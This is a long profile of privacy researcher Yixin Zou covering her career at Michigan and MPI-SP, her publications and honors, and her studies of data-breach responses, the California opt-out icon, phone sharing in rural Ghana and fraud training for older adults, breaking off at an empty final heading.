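# Yixin Zou: career and research, from Michigan to the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy

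## Career, publication venues and honors

Yixin Zou researches usable privacy and security, the study of how people understand and use privacy and security tools and how to design those tools to suit them. She works in Bochum, Germany, at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP), a publicly funded research institute, where she leads the Human-Centered Security and Privacy group. Her field overlaps with human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies the design and use of computing systems in general.

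An online shop might email a customer to say that attackers have copied its customer database, including passwords. She then needs to change her password there and on every other site where she uses it, which a security engineer would call simple. But she may take the email for a scam, not remember which accounts share the password, or plan to do it at the weekend and forget. A clearer email might help her at this point, though stronger encryption at the shop won't. Researchers in usable security study problems like this, and would test different wordings on real people to see which work.

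In her *Research Statement*, Zou writes that most people care about their security and privacy but may not fully understand the risks, and that those who do may still take no action. She quoted two explanations for this in *Improving People's Security and Privacy Behaviors* (Zou, 2022), which she presented to MPI-SP as a job candidate on 1 March 2022. Cormac Herley wrote in 2009 that rejecting security advice is "entirely rational from an economic perspective". Alessandro Acquisti asked in 2013 whether the game had been "designed and rigged so that they can't care about privacy". Herley points to the burden of following advice and Acquisti to the people who set up the choices, rather than to careless users.

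### Education and early career

Zou studied advertising at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from 2015 to 2017, earning a bachelor's degree with the highest honor, which goes to the top 5% of the College of Media. In an earlier version of her CV, Zou (2025) lists an undergraduate paper on public attitudes to the "going dark" debate, the dispute over encryption that keeps police from reading messages. Still, Zou (2022) writes in her dissertation acknowledgements that she knew very little about usable privacy and security when she applied to doctoral programs. She credits Florian Schaub with seeing her potential and introducing her to the field.

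Zou worked on her doctorate at the University of Michigan School of Information from 2017 to 2022. Schaub was her advisor and chaired her dissertation committee, which also included Tawanna Dillahunt, Denise Anthony, Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University and Adam Aviv of George Washington University. Acquisti and Aviv also co-authored several of her papers from those years. Her dissertation, *Understanding and Improving Consumers' Adoption of Online Privacy-Protective Behaviors*, examines why consumers fail to protect themselves online and what would get more of them to do so.

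Zou spent parts of 2019 and 2020 in industry. In 2019 she interned on the Mozilla team behind Firefox Monitor, a service that tells people whether their email address has appeared in a known data breach. She and Schaub had given that team a talk in 2018 on how to write useful breach notices. She also interned in 2019 in the research group of NortonLifeLock, the antivirus and identity-protection company, which gave her a graduate fellowship that year. In 2020 she worked on privacy and data use at Meta. According to her staff profile at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, her research has influenced practice at Mozilla and NortonLifeLock. There is some outside evidence of this for Mozilla, whose design blog featured her research in a 2020 post about Firefox Monitor.

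After her doctorate, Zou stayed at Michigan as a postdoctoral researcher for the rest of 2022. She also searched for a job that year, and her CV lists the same talk, on improving people's security and privacy behaviors, at 15 universities and institutes in the United States, Europe and Asia.

### The post in Bochum

Zou joined MPI-SP in January 2023 and moved to Bochum that spring. In an interview after her first year with CASA, the cybersecurity research cluster at Ruhr University Bochum, she said she had chosen the city "100 percent" because of the institute and the cluster. She cited the Max Planck Society's academic freedom, funding and optional teaching.

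Her CV lists the post as "Tenure-Track Faculty (W2)". W2 is the middle of three pay grades for professors in Germany. *Tenure-track Openings*, a call from the Max Planck Institutes in Computer Science with a December 2025 deadline, describes the terms for posts of this kind. The first appointment lasts six years, and the institute evaluates the holder in the sixth. A successful evaluation can lead to a permanent contract. From the start, the holder leads a team of doctoral students and postdocs, with continuing funding from the institute in addition to any outside grants. If Zou's contract follows these terms, her evaluation falls in 2028.

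Zou's position is probably closest to an American assistant professorship, but without required teaching. She has nonetheless co-taught a course on privacy engineering at Ruhr University every winter since 2023–24, and added one on AI ethics in 2025–26.

Alongside her Max Planck post, Zou is a principal investigator in CASA. CASA describes its principal investigators as a core group with a strong focus on security and privacy, joined by selected researchers from neighboring disciplines. Together they cover computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics and psychology. The German Research Foundation funds the cluster. According to CASA's *Excellence Strategy*, the first funding period ran from 2019 to 2025 and a second, seven-year period began in 2026, with MPI-SP as one of the partner institutions. Zou belonged to the cluster's usability hub in the first period, and CASA still listed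 her among its investigators in June 2026.

### Publication venues and author order

Zou has published most of her work at conferences. She explains on her publications page that the top conferences in computer and information science accept only archival papers, meaning finished work for the permanent record, and are comparable to journals in selectivity and visibility. In many other disciplines, a conference paper would suggest preliminary results, with a journal article to follow. The 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted three of Zou's papers, had an acceptance rate of 12.6%, according to the publication list of CISPA's System Security Research Group, a German security lab.

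In her CV as it stood in May 2026, Zou lists 41 peer-reviewed papers.

| Venue | What it is | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CHI | Main ACM conference on human-computer interaction | 15 |
| SOUPS | Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security, the field's specialist conference | 5 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Leading general security conference | 5 |
| PoPETs | Proceedings of the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium | 5 |
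| USENIX Security | Leading general security conference | 4 |
| CSCW | ACM conference on cooperative work and social computing | 3 |
| TOCHI | ACM journal on human-computer interaction | 2 |
| FAccT | ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency | 1 |
| RE | IEEE conference on requirements engineering | 1 |

Of the 41 papers, 20 appeared in the HCI venues CHI, CSCW and TOCHI, and 14 appeared at security conferences, including SOUPS. The total excludes the undergraduate paper on encryption and includes the requirements engineering paper, which Zou's August 2025 CV listed under lightly reviewed work. Neither choice changes the distribution much.

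Zou has published much faster since she began to run a group. Of the 41 papers, 21 are dated 2025 or 2026, and seven appeared at CHI 2026 alone. She is unlikely to have led all seven studies herself, and the order of names on each paper gives a good first indication of who did what.

Zou explains the author order on her papers in her CV. Students who lead the work come first, in descending order of contribution. Supervising faculty and postdocs are listed from the end, starting with the main sponsor and supervisor as last author. An asterisk marks equal contributions, usually between two people who share first or last place. So on a paper by Lima, Gil Gasiola, Zufall and Zou, Gabriel Lima led the study and Zou supervised it.

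Applying this rule to the whole list shows that Zou moved from leading studies to supervising them. She is first or joint first author of nine papers, all co-authored with Schaub, including two published in 2024, after Zou had left Michigan. She is last or joint last author of 15, all from 2025 and 2026. On the other 17 she is a middle author, contributing to studies that other people led and supervised. The rule is a better guide than treating every paper on a professor's page as the professor's own, but Zou says only that authors "typically" follow it, and author order can't show how two supervisors divided their work.

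### Honors

Zou won her first award in 2018, her first year of publishing as a doctoral student. SOUPS gave its Distinguished Paper Award to her first-author study of how consumers reacted to the data breach at the credit bureau Equifax. Her papers then received Best Paper Honorable Mentions, a distinction for the top 5%, at CHI in 2019 and 2020. Justin Petelka led the 2019 paper, on warnings about phishing emails, and Zou led the 2020 paper, on why people adopt protective practices and then abandon them. In 2021, she received a student paper honorable mention from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, for a study that Hana Habib led on how hard websites make it to opt out or delete data.

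In 2022 Zou won the John Karat Usable Privacy and Security Student Research Award, which SOUPS presents each year. According to the University of Washington Security Lab's *Miranda Wei wins John Karat Usable Privacy and Security Student Research Award* (2024), the judges consider a senior doctoral student's research, efforts to mentor others, and service to the research community. The University of Michigan School of Information's *PhD student Yixin Zou awarded prestigious research award in privacy and security* (2022) gives the same criteria and mentions one winner a year, although there were two in 2024.

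The 2024 ACM SIGCHI Outstanding Dissertation Award covers a wider field, all of human-computer interaction. SIGCHI is the special interest group of the computing society ACM that sponsors CHI. Each year it honors up to five recent doctorates worldwide, judged on technical depth, significance, potential impact and presentation, according to Northwestern Engineering's notice about another 2024 winner, *Karan Ahuja Wins ACM SIGCHI Outstanding Dissertation Award*. Candidates may enter only once, according to SIGCHI's *Outstanding Dissertation Award*. The Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy's *Yixin Zou wins 2024 ACM SIGCHI Award* singles out her doctoral research's effect on the rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Of all her honors, this is probably the best evidence about Zou's own research, since a dissertation has one author and the competition was international.

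Most of the later prizes went to papers led by her students and visitors. In 2025, Lima's study of how ordinary people judge discrimination by algorithms, with Zou as last author, received an Honorable Mention at CHI. That year CSCW gave its Diversity and Inclusion Recognition to a paper by Xinru Tang, a former intern, on what makes people vulnerable. At CHI 2026, an Honorable Mention went to a paper on teaching older adults to recognize online fraud. Yue Deng, who had visited the group from Hong Kong, led it, and Zou was last author. The same conference gave its Best Paper Award, for the top 1%, to a study of online discussion about scam-driven human trafficking across China's borders. Jiamin Zheng was first author and Jingjie Li last. Zou was fifth of six, which by her own rule means she was a supervisor but not the main one.

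Two more prizes came from France. CNIL, the French data protection authority, and EHESS, a graduate school of social science in Paris, jointly give an award for the best social science contribution on privacy. The award is meant to promote research on data protection and civil liberties and bring it to the attention of citizens and decision-makers (CNIL, 2026). The jury consists of social scientists who study digital life. In 2025, the award's first year, the runner-up was a paper by Kyle Beadle and colleagues, with Zou and Marie Vasek as joint last authors, that offers a privacy framework for security researchers who collect data from social media. The award is part of CNIL's annual Privacy Research Day, which received 85 submissions across all disciplines in 2025 (Arfaoui and Toubiana, *Feedback on the 2025 Privacy Research Day*, 2025).

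Zou and her co-authors won the award outright a year later. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *AI Regulation in Focus* reports that the 2026 prize, which CNIL presented on 24 June, went to Lima's paper on whether citizens agree with the European Union's 2024 AI Act. Two of the four authors, Frederike Zufall and Gustavo Gil Gasiola, are lawyers at the Karlsruhe institute. That day's programme, in CNIL's *Privacy Research Day 2026* (2026), listed Lima's paper and two others that Zou co-wrote. She was scheduled to present those two, one of them jointly with its first author, Ankolika De.

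### Conference service

Each year, Zou has taken on more of the unpaid work of selecting papers for conferences in her field. She co-chaired the program committee of USEC, a smaller symposium on usable security, in 2023 and the usability and measurement track at CCS, ACM's main security conference, in 2025. She is vice program chair of the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS) for 2026 and 2027, a role in which she helps run peer review for PoPETs. She was an area chair at FAccT in 2026 and is panel co-chair for CHI 2027.

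Zou has also served on award committees. She was on the Karat award committee in 2024, two years after winning the award, and on the SOUPS best paper award committee in 2025. In 2026 she joined the jury of the CNIL-Inria Privacy Award, which is separate from the prize her group won that June. The CNIL-Inria award goes to a scientific paper on privacy, and CNIL (2026) requires that at least part of the work come from a research center in the European Union.

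## Doctoral research on data breaches and the California opt-out icon

In her dissertation, Zou tried to explain the gap between people's privacy concerns and their behavior, and to find ways to narrow it. For example, people who worry about the security of their accounts still reuse passwords, and those who worry about how companies use their data still accept privacy policies without reading them.

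The dissertation contains seven studies, and Florian Schaub co-authored all of them. Four examine the obstacles, mostly after data breaches. The other three test remedies: a message to get people to change stolen passwords, an icon to help them find privacy settings, and better customer support for survivors of intimate partner violence. The customer support study is an early example of Zou's work on at-risk users.

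### Inaction after the Equifax breach

In 2017 attackers stole the records of more than 146 million people from Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus. These companies collect people's borrowing histories and sell reports on them to lenders. The stolen data included social security numbers and birth dates, which a thief can use to take out a loan in someone else's name. The best defense was a credit freeze, which blocks access to a person's credit report and so stops most new accounts. To be fully protected, a person needed a freeze at all three bureaus, and each typically charged $5 to $10 at the time.

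For *I've Got Nothing to Lose*, Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues (2018) interviewed 24 people about the Equifax breach in January and February 2018. They advertised the study as one about personal finance to avoid attracting mainly people who were already worried about Equifax. Nineteen participants mentioned identity theft as a consequence of the breach, but 14 had taken no active steps to protect themselves. Ten had checked on Equifax's website whether the breach affected them. Four had a credit freeze with at least one bureau, but only one had paid to freeze her reports at all three after the breach. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Equifax data breach consumers heard about it took little action*, Zou said she had expected people to have trouble protecting themselves effectively, but not this degree of inaction.

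Cost and confusion were two reasons for not acting. Half of the participants thought that a credit freeze meant freezing a credit card. Many also expected thieves to pick someone else. One man called himself "a small fish in the pond", while a woman with a high income and good credit thought that thieves would prefer someone like her son, who had a high credit score. Six people thought they didn't need to act because they had had no trouble so far, although a thief can use a stolen Social Security number years later.

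The paper's title refers to participants with little money or bad credit, who felt they had nothing worth stealing. Zou and colleagues call this a fallacy and cite a 2013 survey in which middle-income households, rather than rich ones, were the most likely victims of identity theft. Advice worked best when it came from someone participants trusted. Four people acted on what a relative, colleague or expert had told them, whereas news reports mostly made people aware of the breach without leading them to act.

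Interviews with 24 people can reveal reasons like these but not how common each one is. The participants were also better educated than the average American, and they were reporting their own behavior over the previous four months. I would trust the list of obstacles more than the counts.

### The wording of breach notices

Five of the participants had learned from Equifax's website that the breach "might" have affected their data, and most of them were unsure what that meant. Zou's next study was about this kind of wording. In *You 'Might' Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) analyzed 161 data breach notifications that companies had sent to US consumers in the first half of 2018, chosen at random from a public database kept by Maryland's attorney general. Nearly all were letters.

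The median letter had 1,575 words, which takes about six minutes to read. It scored 46.7 on the Flesch reading ease scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives higher scores to text with shorter words and sentences. By this measure, 97% of the letters were difficult or fairly difficult to read. In 70% of them, the company used words such as "may" and "likely" that left readers unsure whether the breach had exposed their data. In 40%, the company wrote that it had no evidence of misuse. That may be accurate, but it is weak reassurance, since the company may not know what the thieves have done or will do.

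The median letter recommended eight actions, which may have been too many, and most letters didn't indicate which was the most urgent or effective. In 73% of the letters, the credit freeze was one of many options in an appendix. Companies often offered free identity protection, but only 46 of the 124 letters with such an offer highlighted the deadline for signing up. Zou and colleagues recommended shorter letters in plain language, with the most important actions first.

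They did not test the letters on readers, so they had no direct evidence that bad letters cause inaction and proposed it as a hypothesis, based on earlier research about privacy policies. It seems likely to be part of the explanation, but the Equifax participants had also given reasons, such as cost, that a clearer letter wouldn't remove.

### Protective habits and their abandonment

Zou also studied the everyday habits that most security advice concerns. Zou, Roundy and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection*, surveyed 902 people online on 30 practices that experts recommend (12 for security, 12 for privacy and six for identity theft). Earlier research had mostly examined whether people take up such practices, but this survey also covered practices that people followed only some of the time or had given up. Four co-authors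 worked at NortonLifeLock, where Zou had been an intern.

Security practices were more common than the other two kinds. People preferred practices that rely only on their own attention, such as checking a web address, and tools that run by themselves once installed, such as antivirus software. They were less keen on tools that need regular input, such as password managers. They dropped practices or followed them inconsistently when the practices seemed irrelevant or impractical, or when they trusted their own judgment more. In Thomas's *Why we adopt then abandon online safety practices*, Schaub said that researchers and designers need to make the tools easier to use as well as explain why people should keep using them.

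According to Thomas, people with lower incomes reported more protective practices overall. This is surprising because poorer participants in the Equifax interviews often saw no point in protecting themselves. The survey can't establish the reason for the difference. It may be price, since checking a web address is free and a full set of credit freezes usually wasn't. The difference could also reflect who answers online surveys, or how people describe their own habits.

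### People shown their own breaches

Many of the Equifax participants didn't know whether the breach had affected them. Zou and Peter Mayer removed that uncertainty in *Now I'm a bit angry*, a 2021 study they led jointly and wrote with Schaub and Adam Aviv. They used Have I Been Pwned, security expert Troy Hunt's database of leaked accounts, to show each of the 413 participants up to three breaches that had exposed their email address, and asked questions about those breaches.

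Zou reports that participants were unaware of 74% of these breaches. Some felt upset or surprised and others were tired of breaches, but concern was generally low, and most people believed the breach would not affect their lives. Those who already knew about a breach, or were more concerned about it, were more likely to take action.

Zou concludes from this that raising awareness and concern is key to getting people to act. This is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it, because careful people may both follow news of breaches and respond to them. The survey also asked what people intended to do in the next 30 days, and people don't always do what they intend. The researchers needed an experiment that followed participants for longer to find out whether a message can change what people do.

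### The password experiment

Zou based the messages for that experiment on protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers developed in the 1970s, mainly to explain health behavior. According to the theory, people who face a threat judge how bad it would be and how likely it is to happen to them. They also judge whether the recommended response would work, whether they can carry it out, and how much money, time and effort it would take. Someone may be sure that criminals have her password and still do nothing, because she doubts that she can get back into the account.

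Zou, Le and colleagues, including Mayer, Aviv, Schaub and Alessandro Acquisti, ran the experiment in July and August 2022 and published it in 2024 as *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*. Their final sample was 1,386 US adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant saw one real breach, again from Have I Been Pwned, that had exposed a password linked to their email address.

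Everyone also saw a recommendation to change that password. The control group saw nothing more. A second group read about the risks, such as criminals using programs to try a stolen password on hundreds of accounts within seconds. A third group got step-by-step instructions, with a link to the site and a promise that the change would take only a few minutes. The fourth group got both texts. Participants then said whether they intended to change the password, and two weeks later 1,175 of them gave usable answers about whether they had.

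| Message | Intended to change the password | Reported changing it within two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation only | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| Recommendation and risks | 67.3% | 28.0% |
| Recommendation and instructions | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| Recommendation, risks and instructions | 62.3% | 31.1% |

Two of the differences from the control group were statistically significant. The text about risks raised the share of people who intended to make a change by about nine percentage points, and the two texts together raised the share who reported making one by about eight. Zou and colleagues give odds ratios of 1.48 and 1.54 and describe people as that many times "more likely" to intend or report a change, which overstates the effect a little because odds are not probabilities.

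The evidence for these effects is fairly weak. When Zou and colleagues compared all four groups at once, they found no significant difference in either intentions (p = .11) or reported changes (p = .15). They had planned to compare each message with the control group regardless, and not to correct for the number of comparisons. Both significant results had p = .02, but a standard correction for six comparisons would have required p below about .008. The evidence for the combined message was stronger after they adjusted for factors such as people's attitudes to security and the age of the breach (odds ratio 2.18, p = .006), though that analysis used only the 615 people with complete answers. My best guess is that the combined message has a real but small effect.

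The gap between intention and action was much bigger than any difference between the messages. Across all groups, 62.6% of people intended to change the password, but only 27.2% of those in the follow-up reported doing so. Those who changed it took a day and a half on average, so a reminder a few days later might have prompted some of the others to change theirs.

Many people also had good reasons not to change the password, most commonly that they no longer used the account. Half of the breaches were more than four years old, and 87% of participants who had an account on the site logged in once a year or less. Some couldn't find an account, or requested a reset email that never came. Another 89 people deleted the account, which is arguably better than changing the password. Zou and colleagues conclude that inaction isn't always a mistake. I think this is the most useful result of the experiment,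 because a company that counts only changed passwords would record some sensible decisions as failures.

The experiment was a poor test of the theory's coping component because the instructions did not make people feel more able to change the password or make the task seem less burdensome. A message that did both might work better. The results also rely on self-reports. Zou and colleagues offered a $1 bonus for a screenshot of the email confirming the change, but only 77 people sent one, about 24% of those who said they had changed the password. Because all participants came from a paid research site, the sample left out people who are rarely or never online.

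### The California opt-out icon

Some privacy protections fail because people never find them. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people the right to stop a business from selling their personal data. Websites must offer this choice through a link, but people can easily miss a small link at the bottom of a page. An icon might make the link easier to spot, if people understand what the icon means.

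In *Toggles, Dollar Signs, and Triangles*, Habib, Zou and colleagues (2021) set out to design an opt-out icon. Hana Habib of Carnegie Mellon University and Zou were equal first authors. The team also included Schaub, Acquisti, the privacy researcher Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon and the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg of Fordham University.

The team started with design workshops to find ways to picture choice, opting out, and the sale of personal data. They then tested the candidate icons online. In some versions of the test, people saw an icon without any words and described what they thought it meant. Participants also picked the icon that best conveyed telling websites not to sell their data, and the one that best conveyed making choices about how sites use it. The team redrew the most promising icons and tested them again. Meanwhile, they tested different link texts by asking people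 what they thought would happen if they clicked.

Finally, the researchers put combinations of icon and text on a page of an invented online shoe shop. Zou writes in the dissertation that they wanted to know what people expected to happen when they clicked. A good combination would lead people to expect a page with choices about their data, while a bad one might make them think that clicking gave the shop permission to sell that data, which is the opposite of what the law intends.

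A blue toggle-switch icon with the words "Privacy Options" did best. Zou attributes the icon's success to its being simple and familiar. A dollar sign could refer to either the sale of data or the prices on a shop's page. Adding words helped people understand the icons and reduced misconceptions, especially when an icon was unfamiliar. "Privacy Options" worked best for privacy choices in general. For the specific right to stop the sale of personal data, the two texts that the law prescribed, "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" and "Do Not Sell My Info", worked well with most of the icons.

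The team had been sending its results to California's attorney general, whose office was writing the detailed regulations under the CCPA. According to *CCPA Opt-Out Icon Testing* (Cranor, Habib and colleagues, 2020), the team recommended the blue toggle in a first report, and on 10 February 2020 the office published draft regulations with a similar but not identical opt-out button.

The researchers also tested the state's button, showing the original blue toggle to 137 people, the state's version to 134 and a variant of it to 132. People often mistook the state's button for a working switch, like the ones in a phone's settings. This is a serious problem for an opt-out, because someone who believes that one click has changed the setting from "sell" to "do not sell" may leave before reaching the page where the real choice is. After the researchers reported this, the office removed the button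 from its next draft, dated 11 March 2020.

The office later adopted the blue toggle in the official regulations. It also cited the team's research during the rulemaking, according to Zou's dissertation. The evidence that the research influenced policy is stronger than in most such cases, because the state dropped its own design after a test and then chose the one the researchers had recommended. Cranor hopes this kind of collaboration can become a model for other rules on notices and privacy controls, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *The importance of iconography and text*.

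The experiments can't show how many people the icon has helped. The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks, and an orange rectangle on the shoe shop's page drew their attention to the icon and its text. Ordinary shoppers don't get that hint and may never look at the bottom of the page. The researchers also measured what people expected to happen after a click, not whether anyone opted out. A better test would compare completed opt-outs on real websites with and without the icon. The result would still depend partly on the page behind the link, since a company can make opting out slow or confusing.

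## The Bochum group and its studies of unequal digital risk

The participants in Zou's doctoral studies were mostly general US consumers. Since 2023 she has worked more on people whom standard security advice doesn't suit well. She says her group aims to design technology that is safe and equitable for everyone, particularly marginalized and underserved communities. Many of its studies concern at-risk users, people whose circumstances make online harm more likely or more severe.

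Advice to lock a phone with a secret PIN, for example, assumes that the owner can keep both the phone and the PIN to herself. In her interview with CASA, Zou pointed out that women in South Asia are culturally expected to share phones within the household. She added that many people in Kenya rely on cybercafe managers for security advice.

Zou had started working on such problems at Michigan. She led the study of customer support for survivors of intimate partner violence, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2021. An abusive partner may already know the victim's passwords, so advice meant to keep out distant criminals can miss the threat. Zou shared first authorship of a CHI 2022 paper with Janet X. Chen and Allison McDonald on trauma-informed computing, which means designing technology on the assumption that some users have lived through trauma, and taking care not to add to it. In 2021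 she also led a three-week series of workshops on online risks with three senior centers in and around Ann Arbor.

### Members, visitors and grants

Zou's May 2026 CV lists four postdocs and five doctoral students. The postdocs are Tarini Saka, Kentrell Owens, Veronica Rivera and Xiaowei Chen. The doctoral students are Gabriel Lima, Priyasha Chatterjee, Mindy Tran, Guanming Shi and Yasamin Golzar. Zou advises Chen with Thorsten Holz, and Golzar with Marcel Böhme. According to his website, Chen leads a project with police, online platforms, public bodies and financial institutions on how people in the European Union recover from cybercrime.

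Short-term visitors have also done much of the group's research. Four of the 13 former visitors and interns named in the CV led or jointly led the main studies described below: Collins Munyendo, Emmanuel Tweneboah, Yue Deng and Xinru Tang. Some stayed in Bochum. Chen and Tran first came for a short stay, and Tweneboah became a master's student at Ruhr University. Three interns went on to doctoral programs in the United States: Tang at UC Irvine, Jackie Hu at Michigan and Princessa Cintaqia at Boston University. Among the visiting doctoral students, Johanna Gunawan became an assistant professor at Maastricht and Smirity Kaushik became a postdoc at George Washington University.

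In Bochum, Zou works with Angela Sasse, Alena Naiakshina and Karola Marky from CASA's usability hub, and with Veelasha Moonsamy, who works on secure systems. Franziska Herbert of Ruhr University led a 2024 telephone survey of four at-risk groups, with Zou and Sasse among the co-authors. Zou and Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University jointly supervised a study, led by Munyendo, of security advice in nine countries of the "Majority World", a term for the regions outside the rich West where most people live.

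Zou's CV gives these amounts for the institute's share of the group's main grants:

| Subject | Funder | Institute's share | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making content moderation more transparent | German Research Foundation, in a joint program with the US National Science Foundation | €688,690 | 2025–28 |
| Security and privacy for deaf and hard-of-hearing people | CASA | €253,000 | 2024–27 |
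| Improving security and privacy across a whole population | CASA | €253,000 | 2023–26 |
| Protecting young adults from scams on short-video platforms | Google | €56,894 | 2025–26 |
| Privacy preferences in social virtual reality | Meta | €16,352 | 2023 |
| Testing AI fact-checking of social media | German Academic Exchange Service | €12,870 | 2026–27 |

These grants total about €1.28 million, more than half of it for content moderation. Judging by this funding, at-risk users are a large part of the group's work but not all of it, which differs slightly from the group's mission statement.

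### Security habits in 12 countries

Researchers in usable security have mostly studied people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Hasegawa and colleagues (2023), in *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?*, warn that tools and advice based on such studies may be less useful in other societies, where laws, documentation and the way people share devices differ.

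*Digital Security Perceptions and Practices Around the World* (2025) directly compared WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies. Herbert and Munyendo were equal first authors, and Zou was last author. The team analyzed an online survey of 12,351 people that the polling company Kantar had run between December 2021 and February 2022, with at least 1,000 respondents in each of 12 countries. Seven countries counted as WEIRD (Germany, Israel, Italy, Poland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States) and five as non-WEIRD (China, India, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Africa).

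| Survey answer | WEIRD | Non-WEIRD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had experienced online shopping fraud | 20% | 35% |
| Had experienced a romance scam | 8% | 21% |
| Got security information from social media | 27% | 64% |
| Got security information from friends and family | 32% | 44% |
| Used none of the listed information sources | 25% | 7% |
| Used antivirus software | 72% | 71% |
| Backed up data to the cloud | 31% | 47% |
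| Used two-factor authentication | 42% | 38% |

People in the non-WEIRD countries reported more of each of the nine types of cybercrime in the survey. They also looked for information in more places, and almost everyone in both groups took at least one protective measure, so the difference doesn't imply carelessness.

They also relied more on friends and family for advice, though they saw them as a greater risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the risk from family members at 2.39 on average, compared with 1.80 in the WEIRD countries. Both groups still considered criminals and hackers much more dangerous. CASA's *Study reveals country specific differences in the perception of digital threats* therefore advises people to double-check security advice, even from someone they trust.

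The samples weaken some of these comparisons. In India, 58% of participants had a higher education and only 3.8% had a low level of schooling, which is far from representative of the general population. In Saudi Arabia, just 2.4% were 55 or older. Herbert and colleagues acknowledge that their online survey probably reached unusually educated people in the non-WEIRD countries. This may be why more participants there said they knew technical terms such as "spear phishing", a scam message written for a particular person (52% against 31% in the WEIRD countries).

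Averages across five very different countries can also mislead. In the non-WEIRD countries, 24% of participants used VPNs, which hide internet traffic from the local network and can get around censorship, compared with 19% in the WEIRD countries. Herbert and colleagues suggest that people use VPNs and similar tools to avoid surveillance by authoritarian governments. But India and South Africa had the highest rates, at 34% each, and China had the lowest of all 12 countries, at 11%. Some Chinese participants may not have reported using a tool of doubtful legality, but even so, the figures offer little support for this explanation. The survey is better at showing that habits differ than at explaining why, and nearly all its questions were multiple choice.

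### Shared phones in rural Ghana

Tweneboah had worked as a teacher and field officer in Ghana's Upper Denkyira West District, and he returned in June 2024 to interview 41 people in person around five rural communities. He conducted almost all the interviews in Twi, the main local language. Ten of the people charged other people's phones, and 31 lacked reliable electricity, a mobile signal or both. *No, I Can't Be a Security Personnel on Your Phone* (2025), by Tweneboah, Munyendo and Zou, describes how these people keep their phones working and the risks they run as a result.

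Many send their phones to a charging shop or a relative in a nearby town. Charging costs one to five cedis, but the motorbike ride can cost 30, which is more than an hour's pay for farm work. So they give the phone to a neighbor, a schoolchild or a motorbike rider who is going that way. Where there is no local shop, the phone is usually gone for two or three days. Phones get lost or the wrong person takes them home, and some owners have found that someone used their airtime or moved their mobile money.

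About half of the 31 used screen or app locks, as a security expert would advise. But if someone at the charging shop keeps guessing the PIN, the phone or SIM card may become blocked, and unblocking a SIM can mean a long trip to a city. Some people remove the SIM before handing over the phone. One woman hid important messages in her outbox, reasoning that a snooper would open the inbox first.

Poor mobile signal causes a different problem. In some places the signal is strong enough only at certain spots, such as a roadside or a cocoa farm, where as many as 30 people may gather in the evening. They can all hear each other's calls, so people come at quieter times, send texts instead, or speak a language their neighbors don't know. Those who can't make the trip or don't know how to set up an account give their phone to someone else, and may remove its lock first.

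Owners often can't complain when something goes wrong, because they will need the same helper again. Tweneboah and colleagues therefore doubt that the access controls designed for shared devices at home would work. Those controls let an owner refuse access, but refusing a neighbor is hard in these communities. Stricter rules at the shops cause problems too. One shopkeeper returns a phone only to the person who brought it, which stops impostors but prevents an owner who falls ill from sending someone else to collect it.

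Because interviews in a single district can't show how common these problems are across Ghana, Tweneboah and colleagues avoid giving exact counts. They recommend better ways to identify phones at charging shops, but leave the design of new access controls to longer work with the communities. The most useful fix may be a power bank, which would mean fewer trips to the shop, though some people said they couldn't afford one.

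### Fraud practice for older adults

The group has also built and tested a training program, ROLESafe, to help older adults in China spot online fraud. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 150 people aged 50 or over through a community center, randomly assigned them to four groups and analyzed the results of the 144 with complete data.

Everyone first read the same material about the signs of fraud, such as a promise of high returns at low risk. The control group did nothing more. "Experiencers" chatted with a scammer played by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, in an interface resembling the Chinese messaging app WeChat. "Helpers" tried to talk a potential victim, also played by the model, out of a scam. "Observers" read a finished scam conversation. Each person trained on one investment scam and one health scam. After each, they read a new scam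 conversation and identified which of six listed signs it contained.

Helpers and experiencers did significantly better than the control group (p < .001 and p = .002 after correction for multiple comparisons), but observers did not (p = .163). The training made no significant difference to people's confidence in their ability to recognize fraud.

The extra practice may account for part of the gain, because the control group had only the reading, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Observers also got extra material, and their conversations always contained all three signs they were supposed to learn. Experiencers saw all three in only 35% of their chats, often because they lost interest or broke off early, yet only they beat the control group. Taking part seems to have helped, although the difference between experiencers and observers was not statistically significant.

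About a month later, 84 people took a new version of the test, and the differences between the groups were no longer significant. The trained groups' scores stayed about the same, so the result doesn't show that they had forgotten what they learned. The control group's score rose slightly, and with only 17 to 31 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. Deng and colleagues make no strong claim about the cause. The study is good evidence of an immediate benefit, but it is still unclear whether that benefit lasts.

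The study also doesn't show that the training prevents fraud. Every test conversation was a scam, so the test couldn't show whether people had become better at telling scams from honest messages or merely more suspicious. Some helpers were already suspicious. A few took the simulated victim for another scammer, and one refused to get involved.

Fraud can also come through people the victim trusts. Jiamin Zheng led the CHI 2026 Best Paper, which Zou lists under a title beginning "There is no way my own sister would scam me". It examines how users of the Chinese social media platform RedNote discuss scams that draw people into human trafficking across China's borders.

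### The argument against "vulnerable populations"

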